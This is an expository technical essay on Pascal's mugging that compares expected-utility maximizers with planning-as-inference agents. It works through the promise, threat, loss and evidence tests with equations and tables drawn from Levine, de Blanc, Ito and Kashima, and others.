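# Do planning-as-inference agents resist astronomical-stakes arguments better than expected-utility maximizers?

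## Tiny probabilities, enormous payoffs, and what would count as resisting them

Pascal's mugging is a problem in decision theory about agents that weigh outcomes by their probability. A stranger promises or threatens something enormous and asks for a small payment. The agent thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying, but if the claimed stakes are large enough, the tiny chance that the story is true outweighs the payment, and the agent hands over the money. The name plays on Pascal's wager, which argues for believing in God because the possible reward is infinite, but the mugging needs only finite rewards.

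The agents at risk are expected-utility maximizers. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's standards. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and an expected-utility maximizer picks the action with the highest expected utility. Designers of artificial agents commonly start from the same rule. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, the usual aim is to maximize the expected sum of rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) treats this aim as an instance of the maximum expected utility principle.

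A planning-as-inference agent chooses by computing a probability distribution over its actions, given a model of the world and an encoding of its goal. The goal enters as a probability, which cannot exceed 1. Whether this bound protects the agent from the mugger depends on how the goal is converted into a probability, which varies considerably between formulations.

### Two muggings

Gwern Branwen's *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* illustrates the maximizer's rule with a bet on a fair coin. Heads wins 6 dollars and tails loses 4, so accepting is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 dollar on average. Declining is worth 0, so the maximizer accepts. Over many flips it gets richer, which is much of the rule's appeal.

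The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, described a case where the same rule goes wrong. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our supposedly simulated universe to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. (The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation, and the number is far too large to write out.) Yudkowsky worried that a program that actually did the calculation would lack the sense of absurdity that lets a person dismiss the threat.

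Readers objected that the stranger might just as well kill the people after being paid, so the two possibilities cancel. But they would have to cancel exactly, because with stakes this large even a tiny difference between the two probabilities settles the decision. One reply under the post pointed out that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance would predict.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the threat into a promise and adds figures. In this dialogue, the mugger has forgotten to bring a gun, so he offers happy days in exchange for Pascal's wallet. The wallet is worth one happy day, or 1 util. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will deliver on any promise at one in 10 quadrillion, or $10^{-16}$, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would break even. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, and Pascal hands over the wallet because the expected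 gain is 100 utils in exchange for 1.

The trick in Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging" depends on Pascal's utility rising in proportion to happy days, without limit, and on his naming a probability before he hears the offer.

### Why the payoff can outgrow the doubt

An obvious reply is that the agent should doubt the mugger more as the promised payoff grows. According to Branwen, the result depends on how fast the agent's credence (its degree of belief) falls. If it falls more slowly than the payoff rises, the mugger can always name a sum large enough to persuade the agent. If it falls at least as fast, an agent that turned down a small offer will also turn down a large one.

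Yudkowsky argued that credence falls too slowly under Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor in which a hypothesis that takes $n$ bits to write as a computer program gets a prior probability of about $2^{-n}$. The penalty depends on the length of the program, not on the size of the world it generates, and short programs can generate very large numbers. For example, 3↑↑3 is 3 raised to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes. Each extra arrow adds only a few bits to the program but makes the stakes vastly larger.

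The penalty does offset moderately large claims. In the later essay *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) considers an offer to save a googol lives ($10^{100}$). If the full story behind the offer takes more than about 332 bits to write down, its prior probability is below $10^{-100}$ and the offer is worth little. For the penalty to offset a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of a googol), the story would need to be something like a googol bits long, and it plainly isn't. Yudkowsky also thinks Bostrom's number is too small to show the real difficulty, since one can sensibly put the probability that a random stranger has magic powers below one in $10^{18}$.

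Could the agent simply choose a credence that falls fast enough? Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue to find out. Their Pascal sets the probability of receiving $x$ days of bliss at $1/(10^6(x+1000))$, which keeps the expected gain from any one promise below a millionth of a day. The mugger answers by introducing a boss, who has $2^x$ colleagues silently making the same promise of $x$ days. Pascal's expected gain, summed over all the promises he might be facing, now has no finite value. He can repair this by putting the exponent into his own formula, and does, at which point the mugger asks what reason he had for the new formula apart from wanting to keep his wallet. He has none. (Hiller and Hasan's own way out appeals to the many other unseen muggers who might reward a refusal.)

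A steep penalty also causes problems elsewhere. Branwen notes that if the chance of affecting $X$ people is always $1/X$, humanity's chance of doing anything about global warming starts at one in hundreds of billions or worse, because so many future people would feel the effects.

So shrinking credences can block the mugging, but they are hard to justify. Because they are beliefs, a planning-as-inference agent and a maximizer could both adopt them and gain the same protection. A comparison of their decision rules therefore has to hold the agents' beliefs fixed.

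### When expected utility has no value

The mathematician Peter de Blanc proved that the trouble does not depend on anyone making an offer. In the model of de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, the environment is an unknown function that takes in a natural number and returns another. The agent knows the outputs for finitely many inputs and is considering a new input $k$. De Blanc assumes that:

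- the agent gives positive probability to every computable function that fits the known data;
- those probabilities stay above some positive, computable function of the program's place in a list of all programs (the probabilities themselves need not be computable);
- utility depends on the output, and its absolute value is at least as large as some unbounded computable function.

Under these conditions the expected utility of trying $k$,

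$$\sum_f p(f)\,U(f(k)),$$

does not converge. The proof compares two rates of growth. Let $B(n)$ be the largest output on $k$ among the first $n$ programs, leaving out those that never halt. No computable function stays above $B$ for good. The agent's doubt about the $n$-th hypothesis, measured as one over its probability, does stay below a computable function. Infinitely often, therefore, there is a hypothesis that fits the data and whose utility is larger than the doubt about it. Each such hypothesis contributes a term of size at least 1, and a series with infinitely many terms of that size cannot converge. It follows that a computable utility function gives convergent expected utilities exactly when it is bounded.

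*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents that act and observe repeatedly. It shows that if utility is unbounded above, in a way a program can detect, the expected utility of any policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is unbounded in both directions, the expected utility is undefined, and the agent has no basis for preferring one policy to another.

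An agent could avoid the theorem's conditions in several ways. De Blanc says that perhaps the most questionable assumption in the second paper is that utility depends only on the agent's perceptions, as if a person cared about seeing their family well and not about the family. Without that assumption, the theorem no longer applies, although expected utility might still diverge for other reasons. The agent could also consider fewer hypotheses. The LessWrong post *Can you find any reason why this is not a counterexample?* offers a case where an unbounded utility function converges. A commenter replied that the example works because the poster chose which worlds were possible, which de Blanc's first condition forbids. De Blanc suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest remedy.

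### The standard offer

A single mugging with a finite payoff avoids these convergence problems, so it is a cleaner test of how an agent decides. Here, the "standard offer" is a mugging in which paying lowers the agent's utility by 1 unit, and the agent gives credence $p = 10^{-12}$ to the claim that a payoff of size $L$ depends on its paying, net of any chance that paying has the opposite effect. $L$ is a gain that may follow paying in the promise form of the offer, and a loss that may follow refusing in the threat form.

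| | Promise | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of paying | $pL - 1$ | $-1$ |
| Expected utility of refusing | $0$ | $-pL$ |
| Advantage of paying | $pL - 1$ | $pL - 1$ |

The maximizer pays as soon as $pL$ exceeds 1, that is, when $L$ passes $10^{12}$. Paying is worse than refusing by 0.9 units at $L = 10^{11}$ and better by 99 at $L = 10^{14}$. Greater scepticism only raises the threshold. With Bostrom's $10^{-16}$, the maximizer refuses until $L$ passes $10^{16}$, but the mugger can name that number just as easily.

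### Policies and how payoffs move them

The other agents need a little more machinery, and Branwen's coin flip is enough to show how it works.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing. It may pick one action outright or be a probability distribution over actions, written $\pi(a)$. Someone who accepts the coin flip nine times in ten has a policy that assigns probability 0.9 to accepting and 0.1 to declining, while the maximizer assigns probability 1 to accepting.

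Log-odds are another way of writing a probability. A probability $x$ has log-odds $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, so 1/2 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2, and one in a million becomes −13.8. The scale has no upper or lower limit, so an agent's log-odds can still rise however close to certainty it is.

The softmax rule turns utilities into a policy by giving each action a probability proportional to $\exp(u(a)/\tau)$, where $u(a)$ is the action's expected utility and $\tau$ is the temperature. Accepting the coin flip is worth 1 and declining is worth 0, so at temperature 1 the agent accepts with probability $e/(e+1)$, about 73%. At temperature 10 that falls to 52%, and at temperature 0.1 it is above 99.99%. The policy approaches always choosing the best action as the temperature falls to zero, and choosing all actions with equal probability as it rises (*An Entropy Regularization Free Mechanism for Policy-based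 Reinforcement Learning*, 2021).

An agent may also start from a default policy $\pi_0$, the distribution over actions it would follow before considering any payoff. The softmax rule then becomes

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,\exp(u(a)/\tau).$$

With two actions, the agent's log-odds of choosing one over the other are the default log-odds plus the difference in utility divided by the temperature. Suppose the agent by default accepts a coin flip one time in a million. If accepting has a utility advantage of 1 unit and the temperature is 1, the log-odds of accepting rise from −13.8 to −12.8, and the agent accepts about 2.7 times in a million.

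KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from its default:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

The unit of divergence is the nat, which is like the bit but uses natural logarithms. The 73% policy diverges from an even default by 0.11 nats, and certain acceptance diverges from it by 0.69 nats. With the one-in-a-million default, certain acceptance has a divergence of 13.8 nats. If the default gives an action zero probability, any policy that gives it a positive probability has infinite divergence.

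*Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman et al., 2017) derives the softmax rule as the policy that maximises expected reward minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from a default policy. For the coin flip with an even default, accepting 73% of the time scores 0.73 − 0.11 = 0.62, accepting every time scores 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, and staying with the default scores 0.50.

A theorem in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) implies that if no action's estimated value changes by more than $D$, the old and new softmax policies differ by at most $2D/\tau$ nats, where $\tau$ is the temperature. The paper keeps this bound constant by raising $\tau$ in proportion to $D$. In the standard offer, $\tau$ stays at 1 while $L$ grows, so the bound also grows and cannot by itself stop the agent from accepting.

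Under Bayes' rule, you update a belief by multiplying its prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Yudkowsky's example is a hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify and so starts at roughly one in a million. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,048,576 to 1 brings it to about even odds. The mugger in the standard offer would need evidence with a ratio of about $10^{12}$, or 40 bits, to bring the claim to about even odds.

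Under Bayes' rule, evidence adds to the log-odds of a claim, and a utility difference divided by the temperature adds to the log-odds of an action in the same way. Planning as inference relies on this similarity when it puts reward where Bayes' rule has evidence.

For agents with a default policy, the standard offer uses a temperature of 1. The default probability of paying is either 1/2, for an agent with no habit either way, or $10^{-6}$, for an agent that almost never gives money to strangers with such stories.

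### The question and the four tests

With $p$ fixed and $L$ growing, does the agent's probability of paying stay below some limit that does not depend on $L$?

The limit on an agent's probability of paying has to be less than 1, or every agent would count as resisting. The maximizer has no such limit, since its probability of paying jumps from 0 to 1 at $L = 10^{12}$. An agent whose probability approaches 1 without reaching it has none either, because the probability exceeds any limit below 1 once $L$ is large enough. The height of the limit also matters, since an agent that pays at most 99% of the time resists in the formal sense but loses nearly as much as one that always pays. For an agent with no limit, the useful number is the $L$ at which paying becomes more likely than refusing.

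Philosophers call the maximizer's failing "recklessness" or "fanaticism". Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call a theory of value reckless if it prefers some arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough gain to any sure thing, and they argue that a theory that is not reckless must have one of two other unwelcome features. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, uses "fanaticism" for a view that covers extreme disasters as well as extreme goods. Both terms apply to rankings of prospects, while the four tests below concern what an agent does.

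The *promise test* is whether an agent resists the offer in its promise form, and the *threat test* is whether it resists the threat form. The maximizer treats the two forms alike, but other agents need not. An agent whose utility has a ceiling but no floor will resist promises and give in to threats. Beckstead and Thomas think a floor is harder to defend than a ceiling, because further years of bad life do not seem to get any less bad. Some defences work against only one form. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010), a LessWrong post, observes that a commitment to ignore blackmail works against Yudkowsky's mugger but not against Bostrom's, who offers a trade.

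The *loss test* is whether a limit on behaviour also limits the damage. If the price is 1 unit and the agent pays with probability at most $10^{-6}$, the expected loss from one offer is at most a millionth of a unit. But Branwen points out that a mugger could instead demand help in bombing buildings. An action that does $10^{12}$ units of damage, taken with probability $10^{-6}$, still does a million units of damage on average. Muggers can also come back, and an agent that pays 1 unit half the time loses about 500 units over a thousand offers.

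*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), which models programs that design their successors, gives another example of rare behaviour causing a large expected loss. Even if almost all of the programs end up close to the highest attainable fitness, a small chance of a single catastrophic one can drive expected utility to minus infinity. The paper rules this out by assuming that average utility at each level of fitness is bounded and varies continuously with fitness.

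Refusing a threat also carries an expected loss of $pL$ by the agent's own figures, and that loss grows without limit. Any agent that passes the threat test accepts this loss.

The *evidence test* guards against resistance that comes from ignoring large stakes. In *Pascal’s Muggle*, the mugger meets someone who holds that the chance of being able to help a googolplex people is one in a googolplex. The mugger tears open the sky to prove the claim, but the person still refuses, because no experience a human brain could have would supply the googol bits of evidence required. Days later, the same person rejects a colleague's well-confirmed theory of dark energy because it implies that we could have that many descendants.

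The test sets $L$ at a million and shows the agent evidence with a likelihood ratio of $10^{12}$. The agent's credence rises to about 1/2, so paying 1 unit brings an expected gain of nearly 500,000. An agent passes if it becomes likely to pay. The expected-utility maximizer passes easily, though it failed the promise and threat tests. An agent that never pays anyone fails this test, though it passed the other two.

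## Conditioning on success: exact control as inference

In the most literal form of planning by inference, the agent assumes it will succeed and works out how probable each action is, given that success. It then chooses each action with that probability. Researchers call this control as inference.

Take a student who by default revises for half of all exams, and who passes 90% of exams after revising and 30% of the others. Three quarters of the passes follow revision. A student who planned by conditioning on a pass would therefore revise with probability 0.75, up from 0.5. (Conditioning on an event means assuming that it happened and updating every other probability by Bayes' rule.)

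A pass is a real event, and conditioning on a real event changes a policy cautiously. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that conditioning on success never lowers the success rate, and that it changes the policy only as much as the available actions differ in their chances of success. In Russo's example, an agent starts by choosing evenly between two options, which succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. After conditioning, it chooses the first 49.5% of the time and the second 50.5% of the time, and its success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%.

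Rewards vary in size, though, so a reward-seeking agent needs a rule for converting a reward's size into a probability of success. Its response to the mugger depends on that rule.

### The optimality variable

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, starts from an ordinary model of a decision problem. At each time step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$, and the world moves to a new state with probability $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$. Nothing in this model represents reward. Levine therefore adds a made-up yes-or-no variable at every step, the optimality variable $O_t$, where $O_t=1$ means "this step was optimal". Its probability depends on the reward $r$:

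$$p(O_t=1\mid s_t,a_t)=\exp(r(s_t,a_t)).$$

A step with reward 0 is optimal with probability 1. A reward of −1 lowers the probability to 0.37, and −10 lowers it to about 0.00005. A reward above 0 would give a probability above 1, so every reward must be zero or negative.

No sensor ever reports the optimality variable. The agent pretends to have seen $O_t=1$ at every step and works out what else is then likely. Levine admits that the exponential may look arbitrary at first. It is convenient because the chances of optimality at successive steps multiply, and multiplying exponentials adds up the rewards:

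$$p(\text{path}\mid\text{every step optimal})\;\propto\;p(\text{path})\,\exp(\text{total reward along the path}).$$

Here $p(\text{path})$ is the probability of that sequence of states and actions before conditioning. If two paths were equally probable before conditioning and one has an extra unit of reward, that path ends up $e$ (about 2.7) times as probable as the other.

The tutorial brings together older work, which Levine traces back to Rudolf Kalman in 1960. In 2003, Attias proposed planning with inference methods for hidden Markov models. Todorov described a class of decision problems in which the agent in effect picks its next state directly, and Kappen reached the same solution from a continuous-time diffusion process. Toussaint adapted an approximate message-passing method to planning. Ziebart used a mathematically equivalent version without optimality variables to infer people's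 rewards from their behaviour.

### Working backwards to a policy

To find its policy, the agent starts from the last step and passes numbers backwards. The backward message $\beta_t(s,a)$ is the probability that every step from $t$ onwards is optimal, given that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. At the last step this is just $\exp(r(s,a))$. At earlier steps the agent combines the present reward with the messages from the states that might come next:

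$$\beta_t(s,a)=e^{r(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\beta_{t+1}(s'),\qquad \beta_t(s)=\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid s)\,\beta_t(s,a).$$

Bayes' rule then gives the policy:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{\beta_t(s,a)}{\beta_t(s)}.$$

Levine assumes a uniform default policy for simplicity, and points out that this loses nothing because the designer can fold any other default into the rewards. Substituting each message into the one before it leaves a formula that covers every case:

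$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a\mid s)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(\text{total reward from here on})\mid s,a\big].$$

The average runs over everything that might follow the action, including the agent's own later choices under its default policy.

Exact conditioning is similar to the softmax rule, except that it takes the exponential of each of an action's possible rewards and then averages, instead of averaging the rewards first. The two give the same policy if every action has only one possible result.

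The softmax agent and the conditioning agent behave differently when a bet depends on a coin flip. Branwen's bet wins 6 on heads and loses 4 on tails, and a softmax agent with an even default and a temperature of 1 accepts it 73% of the time. The conditioning agent accepts it 99.5% of the time, because the average of $e^6$ and $e^{-4}$ is about 202, against 1 for declining. If heads instead wins 4 and tails loses 6, the bet loses 1 unit on average, and the softmax agent accepts it 27% of the time. The conditioning agent still accepts it 96.5% of the time, because the average of $e^4$ and $e^{-6}$ is about 27. Raising the loss on tails from 6 to 6 million would barely change the conditioning agent's acceptance rate.

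Levine warns of this behaviour. Writing $Q$ for the logarithm of $\beta_t(s,a)$ and $V$ for the logarithm of $\beta_t(s)$, the backward step becomes

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\log\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(V(s'))\big],$$

where ordinary reinforcement learning would have the plain average of $V(s')$. One very good possible next state can dominate this expression even if the likely ones are terrible. An agent that follows it may take extreme risks for a small chance of a high reward, and Levine concludes that the standard model often suits worlds with chance in them badly.

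Economists know the logarithm of an average exponential as exponential utility. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) takes the general form from earlier work by Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues,

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(\lambda\times\text{total reward})\big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the attitude to risk. A positive $\lambda$ values a gamble above its average, and exact conditioning has $\lambda=1$. On this scale the losing coin flip, worth −1 on average, is worth 3.3 units. *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (2021) concludes that control as inference is inherently risk-seeking because its likelihood is an exponential. In the algorithm that paper studies, the effect even strengthens as the controller improves, since a lower average cost raises the effective $\lambda$.

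### The standard offer as a promise

In the promise form of the standard offer, refusing is worth 0, and the exponential of 0 is 1. Paying is worth −1 if the mugger is lying and $L-1$ if the mugger is honest. The odds of paying are therefore

$$\frac{\pi(\text{pay})}{\pi(\text{refuse})}=\frac{\pi_0(\text{pay})}{\pi_0(\text{refuse})}\times e^{-1}\big[(1-p)+p\,e^{L}\big].$$

The agent exponentiates the promised payoff $L$ before weighting it by the probability that the mugger is telling the truth. If the agent is equally likely to pay or refuse by default, it pays 27% of the time when $L=20$, just as it would if the mugger promised nothing. It becomes as likely to pay as to refuse when $L$ is about 28, and it pays 99.8% of the time when $L=35$. Lowering its default probability of paying to $10^{-6}$ raises the point where the two are equally likely only to about 42. The expected-utility maximizer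 refuses until $L$ reaches $10^{12}$.

Greater scepticism about the mugger's story helps very little. The table gives the payoff at which the agent becomes as likely to pay as to refuse, for several levels of credence in the story.

| Credence $p$ | Maximizer | Conditioning, even default | Conditioning, default $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-12}$ | $10^{12}$ | 28 | 42 |
| $10^{-16}$ (Bostrom's figure) | $10^{16}$ | 37 | 52 |
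| $10^{-100}$ | $10^{100}$ | 231 | 245 |

If the agent thinks the mugger's claim is ten times less likely to be true, the mugger must promise ten times as much to persuade a maximizer, but 2.3 more units to persuade the conditioning agent. The mugger must also promise the conditioning agent 2.3 more units if its default policy is ten times less likely to pay.

Larger demands make the comparison worse for the conditioning agent. Suppose the mugger wants the agent to do $10^{12}$ units of damage. The maximizer agrees only if the promised payoff exceeds $10^{24}$, but the conditioning agent has an even chance of agreeing when the payoff exceeds the damage by about 28 units. The conditioning agent therefore fails both the promise test and the loss test in this case.

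A higher temperature weakens this effect because the agent divides every reward by the temperature before taking the exponential. At a temperature of 100 and an even default, the even point rises to about 2,300. But a certain loss of 1 unit then changes the odds by only about 1%, so the agent is nearly indifferent to ordinary losses. No temperature raises the even point above the maximizer's $10^{12}$, since the average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average.

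### The standard offer as a threat

In the threat form, paying is worth −1 for certain. Refusing is worth 0 if the threat is empty and $-L$ if it is genuine, so

$$\frac{\pi(\text{pay})}{\pi(\text{refuse})}=\frac{\pi_0(\text{pay})}{\pi_0(\text{refuse})}\times\frac{e^{-1}}{(1-p)+p\,e^{-L}}.$$

As $L$ grows, $e^{-L}$ approaches 0, so the denominator approaches $1-p$. Even an unlimited loss can at most multiply the odds of refusing by $1-p$, which changes them by one part in a trillion in the standard offer. Both agents therefore pass the threat test easily. The agent with an even default pays 27% of the time whatever the mugger threatens, and the agent with a default of $10^{-6}$ practically never pays.

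They would be just as unmoved by a threat they had good reason to believe. If the credence is 1/2 and the loss is unlimited, the agent with an even default still refuses to pay about 58% of the time, risking a disaster of any size to save 1 unit. It is more likely to pay than refuse only when it is at least 63% sure that the threat is genuine. The agent with the default of $10^{-6}$ would have to be more than 99.9999% sure.

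So the agent fails the evidence test in its threat form. With $L$ at a million and a credence of 1/2, it refuses 58% of the time and so loses an expected 288,000 units, minus the small amount it saves by not paying. In the promise form with the same $L$, it pays before seeing any evidence. It resists threats and is vulnerable to promises for the same reason, which is that the exponential of an outcome's value can be arbitrarily large but cannot fall below zero.

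### Optimism about the world

Exact conditioning updates everything in the model, including beliefs about matters the agent cannot influence. Suppose the agent has paid and the promised payoff is 40. Before conditioning, its credence in the mugger's honesty is $10^{-12}$. Conditional on success it is

$$\frac{p\,e^{40}}{(1-p)+p\,e^{40}}\approx 0.999996.$$

The agent plans as if the mugger were almost certainly honest, because an honest mugger is by far the best explanation of how paying could have turned out so well. Conditioning on success has the opposite effect on threats. If the agent assigns a credence of 1/2 to a threat of size 40 and refuses, conditioning on success lowers that credence to about $4\times10^{-18}$.

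Levine explains the risk-seeking by saying that the conditioned agent behaves as though it had some control over the world as well as over its own actions, with a penalty for assuming that the world departs from its usual probabilities. In the standard offer, the penalty for assuming the mugger is honest is $\ln(10^{12})$, or 27.6 nats, and the benefit is $L$. Once $L$ exceeds the penalty, the agent calculates that it does better by assuming the mugger is honest, which is why the even point falls so close to 28.

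Russo notes a related problem with ordinary success conditioning. Successful runs contain both good actions and lucky draws from the environment, and an agent that imitates those runs can copy only the actions. Russo's guarantee of improvement carries over to the optimality variable, but it only covers the chance of "optimality", which the agent can raise while making itself worse off. At $L=40$, if the agent pays half the time by default, conditioning raises the probability of paying to nearly 1. That almost doubles the chance of optimality, yet each payment gives up 1 unit for an expected gain of $4\times10^{-11}$.

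Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the optimism "an artifact of exact inference in the model, not a feature". The usual repair, KL-penalised control, holds the agent's beliefs about the world fixed and lets inference change only the actions. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) drops the optimality variables and infers a distribution over whole policies, scoring each policy by its expected return. The mugger's promise then contributes $pL$ to a policy's score, so it is discounted for doubt before the score is converted into a probability.

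### A ceiling on reward

The exponential likelihood requires rewards of at most zero, which might seem to limit what a mugger can promise, since no offer could exceed zero.

In practice, designers meet the requirement by subtracting a constant from every reward. Levine notes that if rewards have an upper bound, this constant can be the maximum reward. Kobayashi and Yoshizawa (2021) do this in *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control*, setting the probability of optimality to $\exp((r-c)/\tau)$, where $c$ is the largest reward and $\tau$ is the temperature. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) also subtracts a constant and notes that this shifts every value at a given step equally. The policy therefore does not change, as Rawat also points out.

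The subtraction gives no protection if it happens after the mugger has spoken, because it leaves the policy unchanged. With $L=40$ again, the best outcome is worth 39, so the agent subtracts 39 from everything. The value of refusing falls from 0 to −39, and the chance that refusing counts as optimal is about $10^{-17}$. The chance for paying is about $10^{-12}$, nearly all of it from the case where the mugger is honest. Both are valid probabilities, but their ratio still favours paying by about 87,000 to 1. A larger promise increases that ratio.

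Levine also shows that the requirement is optional. The agent can replace the probability with an unnormalised weight of $\exp(r)$, which has no upper bound, and run the same inference. The upper limit of 1 on probabilities therefore does not restrain this agent.

A ceiling that the designer fixes before hearing any claim does work. If no outcome can count as more than $M$ units better than refusing, then with an even default the odds of paying stay below about $0.37+p\,e^{M}$. For $M=20$ the second term is 0.0005 and the agent pays at most 27% of the time. For $M=40$ the limit is 99.9996%, so the agent passes the promise test but could still pay almost every time. To keep refusal more likely than payment, the ceiling has to be below about 27 units, and lower still against a mugger whom the agent finds more credible. Such a ceiling is a bounded utility function, which a maximizer can use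 equally well.

In learning systems, the maximum reward for a single step may be known, but the model also needs the maximum value of a whole future, which Kobayashi and Yoshizawa describe as generally unknown. *DROP* (2024), a paper on optimism and pessimism in reinforcement learning, uses an implicit maximum return for this value.

Kobayashi and Yoshizawa rescale their learning rule to remove the unknown constant. The rule weights each experience by $\tau(\exp(\delta/\tau)-1)$, where $\delta$ is how much better things went than the agent expected. This weight has no upper limit when things go better than expected, but it never falls below $-\tau$ when they go worse. The agent's learning therefore has the same asymmetry between promises and threats.

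### A likelihood with two limits

The exponential is a choice, and other functions can turn reward into a chance of success. For any such function $f$, with a single decision followed by an outcome, exact conditioning gives

$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(\text{reward})\mid a\big].$$

The function $f$ acts as a utility function, and the odds between two actions shift by the ratio of their average $f$. A promise or threat of any size is then worth at most $p$ times the range of $f$, which is very small if $f$ is bounded above and below.

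The sigmoid, $\sigma(r)=1/(1+e^{-r})$, has such limits. It approaches 0 for very bad rewards, equals 1/2 at a reward of 0, and approaches 1 for very good rewards. In the standard offer, where refusing has a reward of 0, refusing has a 0.5 chance of counting as optimal and paying has a 0.27 chance if the mugger is lying. An agent that is equally likely to pay or refuse by default therefore pays 35% of the time. An unlimited promise raises its odds of paying by about $1.5\times10^{-12}$ and an unlimited threat raises them by even less, so the agent passes both tests.

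The agent is also hard to persuade when it should pay. Refusing already has a 0.5 chance of success and no action can have more than 1, so even a guaranteed fortune only doubles the odds of paying. In the evidence test, with a promise of a million and a credence of 1/2, the agent with an even default pays 56% of the time. The agent with a default of $10^{-6}$ pays about once in 800,000 offers, so it fails the test.

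The protection also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. For very negative rewards the sigmoid is almost identical to the exponential, so an agent that rates its present situation very low is as easy to mug as before. If it rates that situation at −40, refusing has a chance of success of only $4\times10^{-18}$, and a large promise believed with probability $10^{-12}$ again wins by more than 200,000 to 1.

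*Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) compares the two likelihoods in an experiment on a different problem. The agent repeatedly chooses among options whose true rewards drift over time, and it sees only noisy samples of the rewards for the options it picks. Uncertainty from drift is a much stronger reason than uncertainty from noise to sample an option again, because a new sample will reveal something about a reward that has changed. Piray uses the sigmoid likelihood to derive a scoring rule called CAUSE, which adds an exploration bonus to each option's estimated reward, and derives a second rule in the same way from the exponential likelihood.

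The table shows the average reward that each rule lost compared with always picking the best option, over 1,000 simulated runs of 200 choices among four options. Later choices count less toward the loss. The "myopic" rule picks the option with the highest estimate and never explores on purpose.

| What varies between options | CAUSE (sigmoid) | Myopic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift and noise | 39.18 | 59.47 | 163.81 |
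| Mostly noise | 74.04 | 84.53 | 196.91 |
| Mostly drift | 103.30 | 323.29 | 551.35 |

The exponential rule did worse than never exploring in all three settings. Piray traces the failure to the algebra. If the agent's belief about an option is a bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $\Sigma$, conditioning on exponential optimality moves the whole curve upwards and gives the option a score of

$$m+\frac{\Sigma}{1-\gamma},$$

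where $\gamma$ is the discount applied to each later step. Piray set $\gamma$ at 0.95, so the bonus is 20 times the variance. The terms that would have told drift apart from noise are constants that cancel when the agent normalises its probabilities. Nor does faster drift shorten the agent's planning horizon, as it does under the sigmoid. The sigmoid's bonus grows only with the square root of the variance once uncertainty is large.

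These simulations contain no rare jackpots, so they do not directly test resistance to a mugger, but they show that the exponential's optimism can do harm even under ordinary uncertainty. CAUSE relies on several approximations, but it was statistically indistinguishable from the best possible policy in the cases where Piray could compute that policy.

### Adjusting the attitude to risk

Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, keep the exponential likelihood but change how the agent uses it. Their agent can change only its own actions, and it looks for a policy whose paths are as close as possible to the paths conditioned on success. It measures closeness with a Rényi divergence, one of a family of measures that includes the KL divergence. The parameter $\eta > -1$ sets which member of the family it uses.

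For a single decision followed by an outcome, and with rewards in place of their costs, the resulting policy gives each action a probability proportional to $\pi_0(a)\exp(v(a))$, where

$$v(a)=-\frac{1}{\eta}\log\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(-\eta\times\text{reward})\mid a\big].$$

This is exponential utility again, with $\lambda=-\eta$. Ito and Kashima prove that the policy approaches the exact posterior as $\eta$ falls to −1, so exact conditioning is risk-seeking in a precise sense. As $\eta$ approaches 0, the policy approaches that of KL-penalised control, and a positive $\eta$ makes the agent risk-averse. They also prove that $\eta$ makes no difference if the result of every action is certain.

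The payoff in the standard offer is entirely uncertain, so $\eta$ matters a great deal there. If the default gives paying and refusing equal probability, the agent is equally likely to do either at the following payoffs.

| $\eta$ | Promise | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (exact conditioning) | 28 | never |
| −0.5 | 54 | never |
| 0 | $10^{12}$ | $10^{12}$ |
| 0.5 | never | 54 |
| 1 | never | 28 |

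Making a risk-seeking agent risk-averse replaces its weakness to promises with an equal weakness to threats. No value of $\eta$ lets the agent pass both tests. At $\eta = 0$ it treats promises and threats alike, but enough money still changes its decision.

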